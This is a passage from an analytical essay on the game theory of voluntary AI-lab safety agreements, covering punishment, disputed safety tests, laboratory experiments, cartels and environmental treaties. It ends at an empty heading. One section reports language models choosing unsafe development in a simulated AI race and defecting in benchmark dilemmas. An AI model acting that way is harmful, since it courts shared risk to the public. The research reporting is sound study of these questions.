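Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another of its continuations. A punishment that benefits the victim can meet this requirement. The cheat cooperates for a while as the victim takes advantage, and then both cooperate again. The victim has no wish to end the punishment early, and the cheat accepts it because refusing would only prolong it.

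In the payoff table that opened the analysis, mutual restraint gives each lab 2.5. A lab that released early could serve its penalty by holding back its next model while the wronged lab releases, which gives the cheat 0.6 for that generation and the wronged lab 3.2. This punishment is more believable than the threat of an endless race and requires only slightly more patience. If the labs face the same table with each generation of models, it deters a breach when their discount factor per generation is at least 0.37, compared with 0.32 for the endless race.

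The punishment is also dangerous, because in Gan's numbers an advance by one side doubles the chance of catastrophe. A better punishment would have the lab that cheated delay its next model for longer while the wronged lab releases one that has passed its tests. The lab that cheated could also hand over money or computing power.

Such a punishment isn't always available. Farrell and Maskin find that in a prisoner's dilemma, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that both prefer to mutual cheating. When two firms compete on price, the most profitable deals survive only if neither firm gets much less than a third of the profits, which suggests that lopsided agreements are more fragile. In a modified game of rock-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives. Their results cover only two players. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) corrected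 an error in one of the general proofs by using slightly more demanding conditions. The calculation for the two labs doesn't depend on that proof.

The parties may also renegotiate a weaker agreement. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models bodies like the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where any member can block a decision. In one version of the model, two members take turns making proposals, each of which benefits the proposer at the other's expense. A member that loses 0.5 by vetoing will accept a demand of up to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.8, the threat that all later decisions will be empty if it vetoes raises this to 0.9. But once the punishment starts, the next proposer would rather demand 0.5 than propose something empty, and the other member will accept. The threat therefore fails, though the members can keep agreeing to demands of 0.5. Two AI companies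 might similarly respond to a breach by replacing a 13-week delay with a six-week one.

In another version of the model, a higher chance of future rounds can make punishment less credible. If agreeing during a punishment may restore normal relations, members will carry out the punishment only when the chance of another round is between about 22 and 34 percent. Above that range, they value the future enough to give way and repair the relationship.

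### When an honest test looks like a breach

In the trigger-strategy examples above, punishment begins only after someone cheats. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. The price might be low because a member has overproduced or because demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period before colluding again.

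In a well-designed arrangement, no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that the others don't. Price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. Firms join in because holding back alone during a price war is unprofitable, and because each would have a reason to overproduce if they all ignored low prices.

AI companies could have this problem with safety tests. Suppose A tests its model honestly and releases it, but B thinks the test was too narrow. B can't tell whether A skimped on the test or made a reasonable judgment that B disagrees with. If B ignores every doubtful test, A can save money by running poor ones. But if B responds by releasing its own model early, it may end the agreement over a breach that never happened.

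In the two-lab example, suppose the chance of a serious dispute each quarter is 10 percent if both labs test honestly and 60 percent if one of them skips its test. A dispute starts a race in the next quarter.

| Length of the race after a dispute | Value of the agreement to each lab | Largest saving that the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 quarters | 90.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 quarters | 89.2 | 5.4 |
| Permanent | 81.1 | 9.5 |

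With perfect monitoring, the agreement would be worth 100, and the threat of a permanent race would deter a breach worth up to 36. With disputes, the same threat deters a breach worth only up to 9.5, and cooperation lasts ten quarters on average even though nobody cheats. A race of four quarters is less wasteful, but the threat of it isn't quite enough to stop a lab from skipping a safety test to save 5. If clearer standards meant that honest tests led to disputes only 2 percent of the time, the threat of a permanent race would deter a breach worth up to 17.7.

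Green and Porter find that a cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. The labs could likewise make their promise clearer by choosing a narrower test that both know how to judge, but that test might miss dangers that a broader one would find.

The comparison with cartels is imperfect because Green and Porter's firms cannot single out a suspect, while labs usually know whose test is in dispute and can ask for more evidence. But if B can respond only by releasing its own model, its response also harms every other party to the agreement. Disputes also make forgiveness more tempting, because a lab that is fairly sure its rival was honest has little desire to race. But if labs always excuse mistakes that look honest, they will see more deliberate violations disguised as honest mistakes.

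### Staff, conscience and reputation

One objection to this is that fear of rivals isn't the only reason companies keep their promises. Researchers may quit if their employer ships an untested model. Executives may think it is wrong to break a promise, and customers may leave a company that breaks one.

The best-response test can include these motives in the payoffs. In the two-lab example, a release worth 50 outweighs future cooperation worth 36. If breaking the promise would also lead to resignations that the lab counts as a loss of 20, the lab does better by waiting. Farrell and Rabin report that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate only if the other player does.

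Suppose A and B face the earlier table only once, so neither can respond later, and A's conscience subtracts 1 from its payoff for cheating a rival that has kept its word. Releasing while B holds back is then worth 2.2 to A instead of 3.2, so A does better by waiting, which is worth 2.5. But if A expects B to release, it still prefers to release, since it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. The prisoner's dilemma has become a game like Aumann's, in which A has to be at least 57 percent sure that B will wait before it will wait too. An agreement backed by a moral motive can therefore pass the test and still fail because A doesn't trust B enough.

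Conscience can prevent a breach that nobody would ever discover, but reputation deters a breach only if customers and future employees would learn of it and be willing to act on it. A customer who depends on the best available model may disapprove of its release and still buy it. Staff may be willing to resign only if enough colleagues do the same, and those who own shares may gain from an early launch.

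There is also a risk of counting the same motive twice. Aumann noted in his Nobel lecture that the theory of repeated games can explain trust, loyalty and even altruism in terms of self-interest. If a company behaves loyally because it wants its rivals to cooperate later, the 36 already includes that motive.

The larger danger is that the test becomes empty because no behavior could count against the theory. If a company waits, an analyst can say that conscience outweighed the gain, and if it ships, that conscience was too weak. To avoid this, the analyst has to state the motives and roughly how strong they are before the outcome is known. For example, a prediction that avoiding resignations is worth 20 to the lab implies that it will wait when the release is worth 50 and ship when it is worth 60. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* takes this approach to a moral motive. It hypothesizes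 that an oath to tell the truth will make people's messages more reliable, then tests this in a coordination game.

### Who signs and who decides on release

People within a company can also differ in how bound they feel by a promise and how much they value future benefits over immediate ones. Gan recounts that the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, but a release may also depend on product managers, a board, large investors, or a chief executive's successor.

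Suppose a chief executive who signed a pledge would feel personally disgraced by breaking it and counts this as a loss of 20. Breaking the pledge would also forfeit future cooperation worth 36, for a total loss of 56, so the executive would refuse a release worth 50. A product manager who expects to leave the company soon might feel no such disgrace and have a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Future cooperation would then be worth only 16 to the manager, who would ship. Having someone other than the signer decide can also help the agreement, for example if a safety committee can block a launch that the chief executive wants.

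A signature may not even show what the signer wants. In their study of consensus, van Elteren and Kleshnina show that a member may let a proposal pass because it supports the proposal, because blocking would gain it nothing, or because a veto would endanger future cooperation, and the record is the same in each case. A company might likewise sign a popular pledge to avoid the embarrassment of refusing, which will have passed by the time its model is ready.

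Rivals have to guess who will make the decision. Suppose A is certain that B's chief executive will keep the promise but sees a 20 percent chance that someone else at B will overrule the executive and ship. A is then only 80 percent sure that B will keep the promise, and in Aumann's game that isn't enough for A to hold back.

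## What controlled experiments have found

Outsiders can't easily tell whether one company trusts another enough to hold back, but researchers can create the same problem in a laboratory and count how often people cooperate. They can vary the payoffs and the chance that the players will meet again, and so compare games that pass the best-response test with similar games that narrowly fail it.

### Repeated games with an uncertain end

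Dal Bó (2005) made this comparison in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, with up to 60 people at a time playing prisoner's dilemmas for money on computers. In half of the sessions, a public random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play again. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor.

He used two versions of the game, with payoffs in points:

| | Both cooperate | Cheat alone | Cooperate alone | Both cheat | Chance of another round needed |
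|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 65 | 100 | 10 | 35 | 54% |
| Version 2 | 75 | 100 | 10 | 45 | 45% |

The last column comes from the condition for two labs when a rival responds after one round. In version 1, for example, a player who cheats gains 35 once and loses 30 in each later round, so the threshold is 35/65, or about 54 percent. If the chance of another round is 50 percent, cooperation meets the condition in version 2 but not in version 1. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of outcomes when cooperation was an equilibrium and in less than 3 percent when it was not.

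The condition therefore predicted where cooperation would appear, even though the two versions differ by only ten points in two of the payoffs. But even in the version that met the condition, at least one player cheated about four times out of five.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) helps explain this shortfall. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices, and estimated how often people cooperate in the first round of a game. In the example below, mutual cooperation is worth 1 more per round than mutual cheating. A player gains another 0.5 by cheating a cooperator, and loses 0.5 by cooperating with a cheat instead of cheating too. The cooperation percentages are their estimates. The confidence column uses the formula from Aumann's game and assumes that each player either always cheats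 or cooperates until the other cheats.

| Chance of another round | Confidence needed in the other player | Cooperation in a person's 1st game | 7th game | 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | Fails the test | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

When the chance of another round is 50 percent, cooperation passes the best-response test, but only about half of experienced players cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from the full data that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is worthwhile even for a player with very little confidence that the other will cooperate. This is good evidence that the problem of trust in Aumann's game affects real behavior, and that an agreement should pass the test by a wide margin.

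Experience matters as much as the payoffs. Raising the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 percent increases cooperation by about 14 percentage points in a person's first game and 61 points in the fifteenth, though the last figure is less certain because fewer than half of the participants played that many games. An earlier experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as people gained experience.

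AI companies have released many models, but a company may never before have had to delay a valuable release under an agreement with its rivals. If so, the first-game results could be the better guide, and they suggest that even well-designed incentives would have only a modest effect. But companies can hire people to work out the incentives in advance, while laboratory volunteers have to learn them by playing.

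Several conditions that help people cooperate in the laboratory may be missing among AI companies. In experiments that Dal Bó reviews, Duffy and Ochs found 55 percent cooperation when the same two people kept meeting, with a 90 percent chance of another round, but only 6 percent when people changed partners after every round. Fouraker and Siegel found some cooperation in markets with two firms and none in markets with three. Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation fell as the public signal of what players had done became noisier. Signals of compliance among AI companies would likely be noisy if safety tests are open to dispute.

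### When everyone knows the last round

Dal Bó also ran games with a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the games with a random end. A longer game might encourage cooperation for reasons other than fear of retaliation, and matching the lengths separates the effect of that fear from the effect of length. In the last round of the fixed games, people cooperated about as rarely as people who played only once. They also cooperated less in the first round than people in random-end games of the same average length.

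Dal Bó cites four experiments with prisoner's dilemmas that lasted exactly ten rounds, in which cooperation started high and fell towards the end. In his own games of fixed length, players cooperated more than 20 percent of the time at first and learned to cheat as they gained experience. These results support the idea that a foreseen breach weakens earlier promises, although cooperation unravels more slowly than backward induction predicts.

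Two labs with a known release date might therefore keep their smaller promises for longer than the theory implies. The risk of breaking them would grow if the labs learned over several release cycles when cooperation usually ended. An uncertain date would help, although a company usually knows much more about its own launch date than its rivals do.

### People in an idealized AI race

The experiment closest to this subject is in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026). They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. About 44 percent of the final sample were from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland. Participants were paired, and each pair played one race as companies developing a technology.

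In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player also earned money in every round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player is unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the player's group.

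Being unsafe is the better choice in any single round because it earns more and brings more progress whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones, 2.0 each against 1.0, so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma comes from the risk of a setback at the end. Two players who are always safe tie, and each expects 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, for a total of 59. Two players who are always unsafe would each expect 50 + 18 = 68, but they keep it only if they avoid a setback, so they do better than the safe pair only if the maximum risk is below about 13 percent.

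| Maximum risk | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

However, a player who is always safe is easy to exploit, so restraint can last only if players respond to a rival's unsafe choices. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player is unsafe once against a rival who is always safe. The unsafe player wins by half a step and, without a setback, earns 2.4 + 8 + 100 = 110.4. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, the chance of a setback after one unsafe round in nine is only 10 percent, so the expected payoff is 99.4.

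Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would influence their choices. Neither prediction held, though people did make more unsafe choices in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. Inexperience may partly explain the weak response to risk, since everyone played only one race, and the pooled data from repeated dilemmas show that people respond much less to incentives in their first game.

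### What falling behind does

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns in the 2,888 choices that people made after the first round. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. Among players who had just been safe, the odds of being unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had been unsafe, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.7. For a player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, that is a rise to about 65 percent.

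This is encouraging for an agreement that relies on retaliation, because people seem to respond to a breach without being told to. But part of the pattern may come from differences between pairs. In the researchers' preplanned model, which lets the general level of unsafe play vary between pairs, the estimated effect of the rival's move was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

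The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe choice by 0.296 (standard error 0.149). At that rate, a player who would be unsafe half the time when level would be unsafe about 57 percent of the time when one step behind, with a 95 percent interval from almost no change to about 64 percent. Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the estimate falls to 0.238 and is no longer statistically significant.

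The effect also depends on what the player has just done. If the player was unsafe in the previous round and the rival was safe, the estimated effect reverses, and a player who is ahead is slightly more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler model that averages over these situations shows no clear effect of position. Frequent unsafe play also tends to put players ahead, which makes the effect of position hard to isolate. The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is more than these estimates can support.

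Even if the effect is real, the payoffs may explain it without any fear of losing. Only a winner or a player who ties can suffer a setback, so a player who has no chance of catching up risks nothing by being unsafe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, losing can even be better than winning. For example, if one player is always unsafe for nine rounds, while the other is safe once and unsafe afterwards, the loser keeps 16.6 and the winner expects only 11.8.

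A setback in the experiment hurts only the player responsible, as in the evolutionary model by Han and colleagues, whereas the catastrophe in Tan's model is shared. The players also can't make promises, so the experiment can't show whether people would keep them. Fernández Domingos and Han say future experiments should test commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns, among other things.

### Language models in the same race

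*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, tested AI language models in the same game. It compared 60 sequences of choices from each of seven models with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

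A model can be unsafe about as often as people are and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54 percent of the time, close to the human average, but the rival's last move, which mattered most for people, did little to predict its choices. Pham and colleagues also found 11 common patterns, which covered about 87 percent of the sequences. People produced all 11, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. After the first round, that model was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so it responded to the payoffs much more sharply than people did.

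These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave, because changing the instructions can change the results so much. Pham and colleagues varied whether models were told that the executive they represented was cautious or bold. In the models tested this way, the rate of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play. Unlike a company, a model also has no investors to satisfy and loses nothing in a setback.

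Models may not understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly predicted how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are far more capable, so those models may have understood the race much better.

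### Promises, contracts and mediators

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on a wider set of problems, including 490 one-off prisoner's dilemmas about matters such as autonomous weapons. When each model played against itself, both sides cooperated in 47 percent of the dilemmas on average, but the figure was 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The wording again had a large influence on the result. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models chose to cheat about 91 percent of the time.

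Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories, and these results are more useful for voluntary agreements. They told six of the models that the parties could exchange messages, sign contracts, face penalties for cheating, pay each other or follow a mediator's advice. Each arrangement increased the share of choices that were best for both parties together, by between 3 percentage points for contracts and 31 for a mediator.

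But messages and contracts made one type of game, Chicken, more dangerous. In Chicken, each side wants to advance if the other will give way, and the worst outcome is for both to advance. Models that predicted the other side would give way often advanced. Both sides advanced in 6 percent of these games with no added arrangement, 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts.

That could matter for AI races. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race is 60 percent, the payoffs in Gan's table change from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of Chicken. A lab then holds back only if it thinks its rival will release, so a convincing promise from the rival to wait can remove its reason to hold back. The language-model results are only weak evidence that this would happen between companies, but the payoffs also give reason to expect it.

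In GT-HarmBench, players always exchange messages before choosing their actions, so the benchmark can't test whether that order matters, as it did in Charness's games with people. Its stories also supply the contract or mediator, so the models never have to decide whether to set up an institution that could punish them, or who will pay for it.

### A larger temptation at a known date

None of these experiments reproduces the main difficulty of a release, which is that the gain from cheating jumps at a time the parties can foresee. Dal Bó and Fréchette included only experiments in which the payoffs and the chance of another round stay constant throughout a game. In the AI race experiment, the payments for each round and the size of the prize are also fixed, and the players don't know when the race will end.

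In the pooled data, people cooperate less in games where cheating gains them more. If one unit is the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual cheating, each additional unit of gain from cheating lowers cooperation in the seventh game by about 12 percentage points for a player in otherwise average conditions. The gains in these experiments range from 0.09 to 2.57 units. In the two-lab example, skipping a safety test saves 5 when the difference between cooperating and racing is 4 a quarter. That is 1.25 units, well within the experimental range. Shipping early gains 50, or 12.5 units, which is nearly five times the largest gain in the experiments.

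The money at stake is also tiny. Someone who cheated a cooperator in the first version of Dal Bó's game gained 35 points, or about 18 cents. People might break a promise more readily for a large sum, or they might think harder about the consequences, and these experiments can't show which.

The fixed-length games come closest to a release because they contain a known moment at which cooperation fails the best-response test. Cooperation fails in the last round because no rounds follow, while the gain from cheating is the same as before. Near a release, it fails because that gain has grown, even though the parties will still deal with each other later. People may treat the two cases differently, since a player who cheats before the last round still has to face the other player.

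A fairly simple direct test would have pairs play a repeated dilemma with an uncertain end, in which cheating pays ten times as much in round six. One group would know this from the start, and another would know only that such a round might come. A third group could agree to cooperate less in that round, as firms do in a boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. If the theory is right, the first group should begin to cheat before round six, the second should cheat mainly when that round arrives, and the third should keep cooperating as long as the smaller promise is worth keeping.

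## What cartels and environmental treaties show

Companies in cartels and governments in treaties have far more to lose than laboratory players, who risk a few cents. Most cartels and treaties, like voluntary safety agreements, have had to hold without a court to enforce them. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews dozens of studies of cartels, some illegal and some lawful. Before the Second World War, members of lawful international cartels generally assumed that no court would enforce their contracts. They could meet openly, ask each other for figures and agree on penalties, but had to enforce those penalties themselves.

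Cheating on a cartel benefits customers, while breaking a safety agreement may harm the public. Cartel members also see the profits from restraint within weeks, whereas a developer that holds back a model mainly gets a lower chance of disaster, which it can't observe. That difference should make cartels easier to sustain. But governments prosecute cartels and customers have reason to undermine them, while both might support a safety agreement if antitrust law allows it.

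### How long cartels last and why they end

Across the samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare, the average cartel lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Among 42 international cartels that prosecutors broke up in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted between four and six years, and a few lasted for decades. That is not a bad record for a business arrangement, given that about 62 percent of new firms in one set of American data left their industry within five years.

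Researchers can study only the cartels that prosecutors caught or that left records, so their samples are not random. Some cartels also formally existed for years with little effect on prices, much as a company might keep a safety policy on its website that influences none of its decisions.

Cheating ended fewer cartels than economists long expected. In four international samples, secret cheating and open quarrels over market shares together accounted for between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns. Levenstein and Suslow separate the two in case studies of 19 industries. Cheating ended fewer than 10 percent of those cartels, bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and the entry of new competitors ended just over a third. Wars and legal action ended most of the rest.

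Members may still have been tempted to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow argue that successful cartels spent so much on monitoring each other that cheating became a secondary problem. When monitoring or the threat of punishment failed, members could quickly start cheating. In the bromine cartel, Dow Chemical had agreed to stay out of markets reserved for German producers. War then stopped the Germans from exporting, and once Dow realized they could no longer punish it, it began selling in those markets.

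### A railway cartel and its price wars

The Joint Executive Committee was the least stable cartel in the 19 industries and the one economists have studied most. This group of railways fixed freight rates between the American Midwest and the East Coast in the 1880s. Its agreements broke down so often that grain brokers stored their goods in Chicago and waited for the next price war.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and concluded that rates fell not only because demand and costs changed, but also because the railways switched between colluding and competing. The switches fit Green and Porter's model, in which price wars deter cheating and occur even though nobody cheats, but they would also fit a cartel whose members did cheat.

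Rotemberg and Saloner had cited the same railways as support for their own theory, in which high demand forces a cartel to lower its price. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) tested both theories, looked for signs of secret price cuts, and found some support for Green and Porter. Another historian of the railways concluded that these cartels failed simply because they could not prevent cheating. If researchers can interpret six years of weekly prices in all these ways, a handful of AI releases is unlikely to show whether a developer that shipped early was cheating, retaliating or making an honest judgment about safety.

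The railways' finances may also have mattered. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railways with the express companies, which carried parcels and ran a cartel in the same period. The railways were heavily in debt, while the express companies were all creditors, and the express cartel never broke down. The industries differed in other ways, so debt may not be the reason. But Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Changes in a firm's own discount rate affected how long its cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. In the two-lab example, δ can therefore differ between the labs and can fall suddenly for one of them, so a developer that has to raise money this quarter may break a promise that its richer rival would keep.

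### Whether cheating rises with the gain

Rotemberg and Saloner's theory implies that cartels should be weakest when demand is high, because cheating is most profitable then. Some of the evidence fits this, including the finding that prices fell when employment rose among American highway builders who rigged their bids. A study of pre-1914 German cartels found that prosperity made the more successful members tired of the restrictions. A study of Japanese export cartels found that they ended sooner where demand was growing faster.

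By contrast, American export cartels were more likely to end during downturns that their members could anticipate, and American tin and steel cartels collapsed in the depression of the early 1890s. In the 19 detailed case studies, booms and recessions seem to have made little difference. Levenstein and Suslow's clearest statistical result is that unpredictable demand destabilizes cartels, whether demand rises or falls.

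High demand is only a rough measure of temptation, however. A recession reduces what a firm can gain by cheating but may leave it desperate for cash, so that it values the gain more. None of these studies measures what each member would have earned by cheating on a given day. They give little reason to think that cartels usually fail in booms, but they are weaker evidence against the broader claim that members cheat when cheating pays.

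The opening of the Great Lakes is a closer parallel to a release because the railways knew it was coming. Every spring the ice melted and ships began to compete with the railways for grain. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, model a cartel that expects a large and lasting drop in demand. Before the drop, the cartel can't sustain the price that would maximize its members' joint profits, because they have too little future profit to lose. It may have to lower its official rate as the drop approaches. In the railway data, Lobato and Walsh find that the number of weeks left before the lakes opened helps explain cuts in the rate.

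This is some of the best evidence that a foreseeable date can weaken an agreement in advance, and that members may respond by asking less of each other. But grain owners who could wait a few weeks for a ship would have bargained harder anyway, which could also explain this. The parallel is also imperfect, because the railways had less to lose as the date approached, while a developer near a release has more to gain.

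### How many parties a treaty can hold

Cartels mostly had trouble with outsiders and with bargaining, and treaties have similar trouble with countries that would rather not sign. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studies how many countries will sign a treaty that no third party can enforce. Such an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

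*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through an example with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/8. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, the point at which the last unit costs as much as the country itself gains from it. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so each of k members cuts 40k units. Outsiders still cut 40.

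| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

In the FAO example, an agreement of three is stable because a member that left would get 4,600, the same as it gets by staying, and an outsider that joined would see its payoff fall from 6,200 to 5,600. The agreement raises the total payoff of all ten countries from 38,000 to 57,200, but this increase is only about 12 percent of what full cooperation would bring.

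Full cooperation fails even though it would leave every country far better off. A country that leaves a ten-member agreement cuts its own effort from 400 units to 40, which saves it 19,800. The nine remaining members respond by reducing their effort only from 400 to 360 each. The extra pollution from all ten reductions costs the leaver 7,200, so it gains 12,600 by leaving. The others could hurt it more by abandoning the treaty, but they would also hurt themselves, and in this model they never do so.

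The result that three countries sign depends on the formulas for costs and benefits. With other formulas, the number that sign can be anything from none to all. Barrett finds more generally that many countries sign a demanding treaty only when it achieves little beyond what they would have done anyway. When one of many countries leaves, the others lose little, so it is in their interest to respond only mildly.

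Countries that interact repeatedly can punish breaches more harshly. In the example, if they threaten to stop cooperating forever, a discount factor of one half is enough to keep any number of them cooperating. But they would want to renegotiate after a breach, so Barrett also works out which treaties survive renegotiation. The prospect of renegotiation still limits cooperation, to a degree that varies with the problem. With one of the FAO report's formulas, 100 very patient countries can sustain full cooperation when it raises their total net benefit by about 72 percent, but not when it would raise it by 127 percent. In his 1998 paper, Barrett found that three countries can be too many for some problems and that 200 can be few enough for others.

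A group of six AI developers is small by the standards of treaties, which should make an agreement easier to sustain. But if a developer believes that the other five will hold back even if it leaves, it has the same reason to leave as a country that expects the other members of a treaty to comply without it.

### Trade restrictions in Montreal, and none in Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, seems to contradict Barrett's pessimism. Nearly every country joined, and the obligations were strict. One reason may be that countries outside the treaty could expect to lose trade. The treaty banned trade between members and non-members in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), products containing them and products made with them.

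Suppose the ten-country example includes such a ban, and each country loses 1,500 in trade for every country on the other side of the treaty. A country that leaves an agreement of ten then loses 13,500 in trade with the other nine. Its payoff as an outsider falls from 32,600 to 19,100, which is less than the 20,000 it gets by staying, so full cooperation is now stable.

The trade ban also hurts members when the agreement is small. If only three of the ten countries join, each loses trade with the other seven and would rather leave. Once eight have joined, all eight want to stay and the other two want to join. Countries therefore need some assurance that enough others will sign. The Montreal Protocol provided it by taking effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it.

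The threat was also credible because members had their own reasons to keep out CFCs from non-members. Imports would have undone the members' cuts and taken business from their manufacturers.

According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining the Montreal Protocol. It signed in 1992, as the trade ban shrank its potential export market and members promised to help pay for the phase-out. Because India faced the ban and was offered the money at the same time, it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

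The treaty may have required little sacrifice from the richest countries. In the FAO report's chapter *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain $1,373 billion. It had no reason to cheat, so its compliance doesn't show that the treaty could restrain a country with a reason to cheat. The restrictions probably did more to bring in countries like India than to keep the United States in compliance.

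The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It had no comparable trade restrictions, so a country that stayed out could benefit from others' cuts and keep trading with them as before. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a member country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 percent. But each country had to agree to its next target, so it could ask for an easier one or leave. Canada avoided the penalty by withdrawing in 2011. The countries that stayed met their targets, some by buying emission credits from others. The collapse of Soviet-era industry and the recession after 2008 had made the targets much easier for many of them to meet.

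Barrett told Inside Climate News that the world had just shrugged when India announced plans to double its coal production shortly before signing the 2015 Paris Agreement. India's government had chosen differently on CFCs, where it faced different payoffs.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974, scientists paused some genetic research without trade restrictions or a formal treaty. That July, American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumors, into a form that could multiply in bacteria. Several signatories worked in the field and were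 asking to delay their own research. Compliance seems to have been widespread.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health replaced this voluntary agreement with detailed guidelines and made them a condition of its grants, so it could withdraw money from scientists who did not comply.

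The scientists lost time and perhaps some discoveries, but they could work on other problems, and no company had a finished product waiting. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Scientists compete to be first, but delaying every laboratory affects who finishes first less than delaying only one. A scientist who secretly did a forbidden experiment could get credit for it only by publishing, which would reveal the breach.

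An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a breach whether or not anyone sees it. The 1974 pause is good evidence that competitors will accept a short and narrow delay when they know a meeting will soon be held to reconsider it. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if they had a valuable product ready to sell.

### What the lasting agreements had in common

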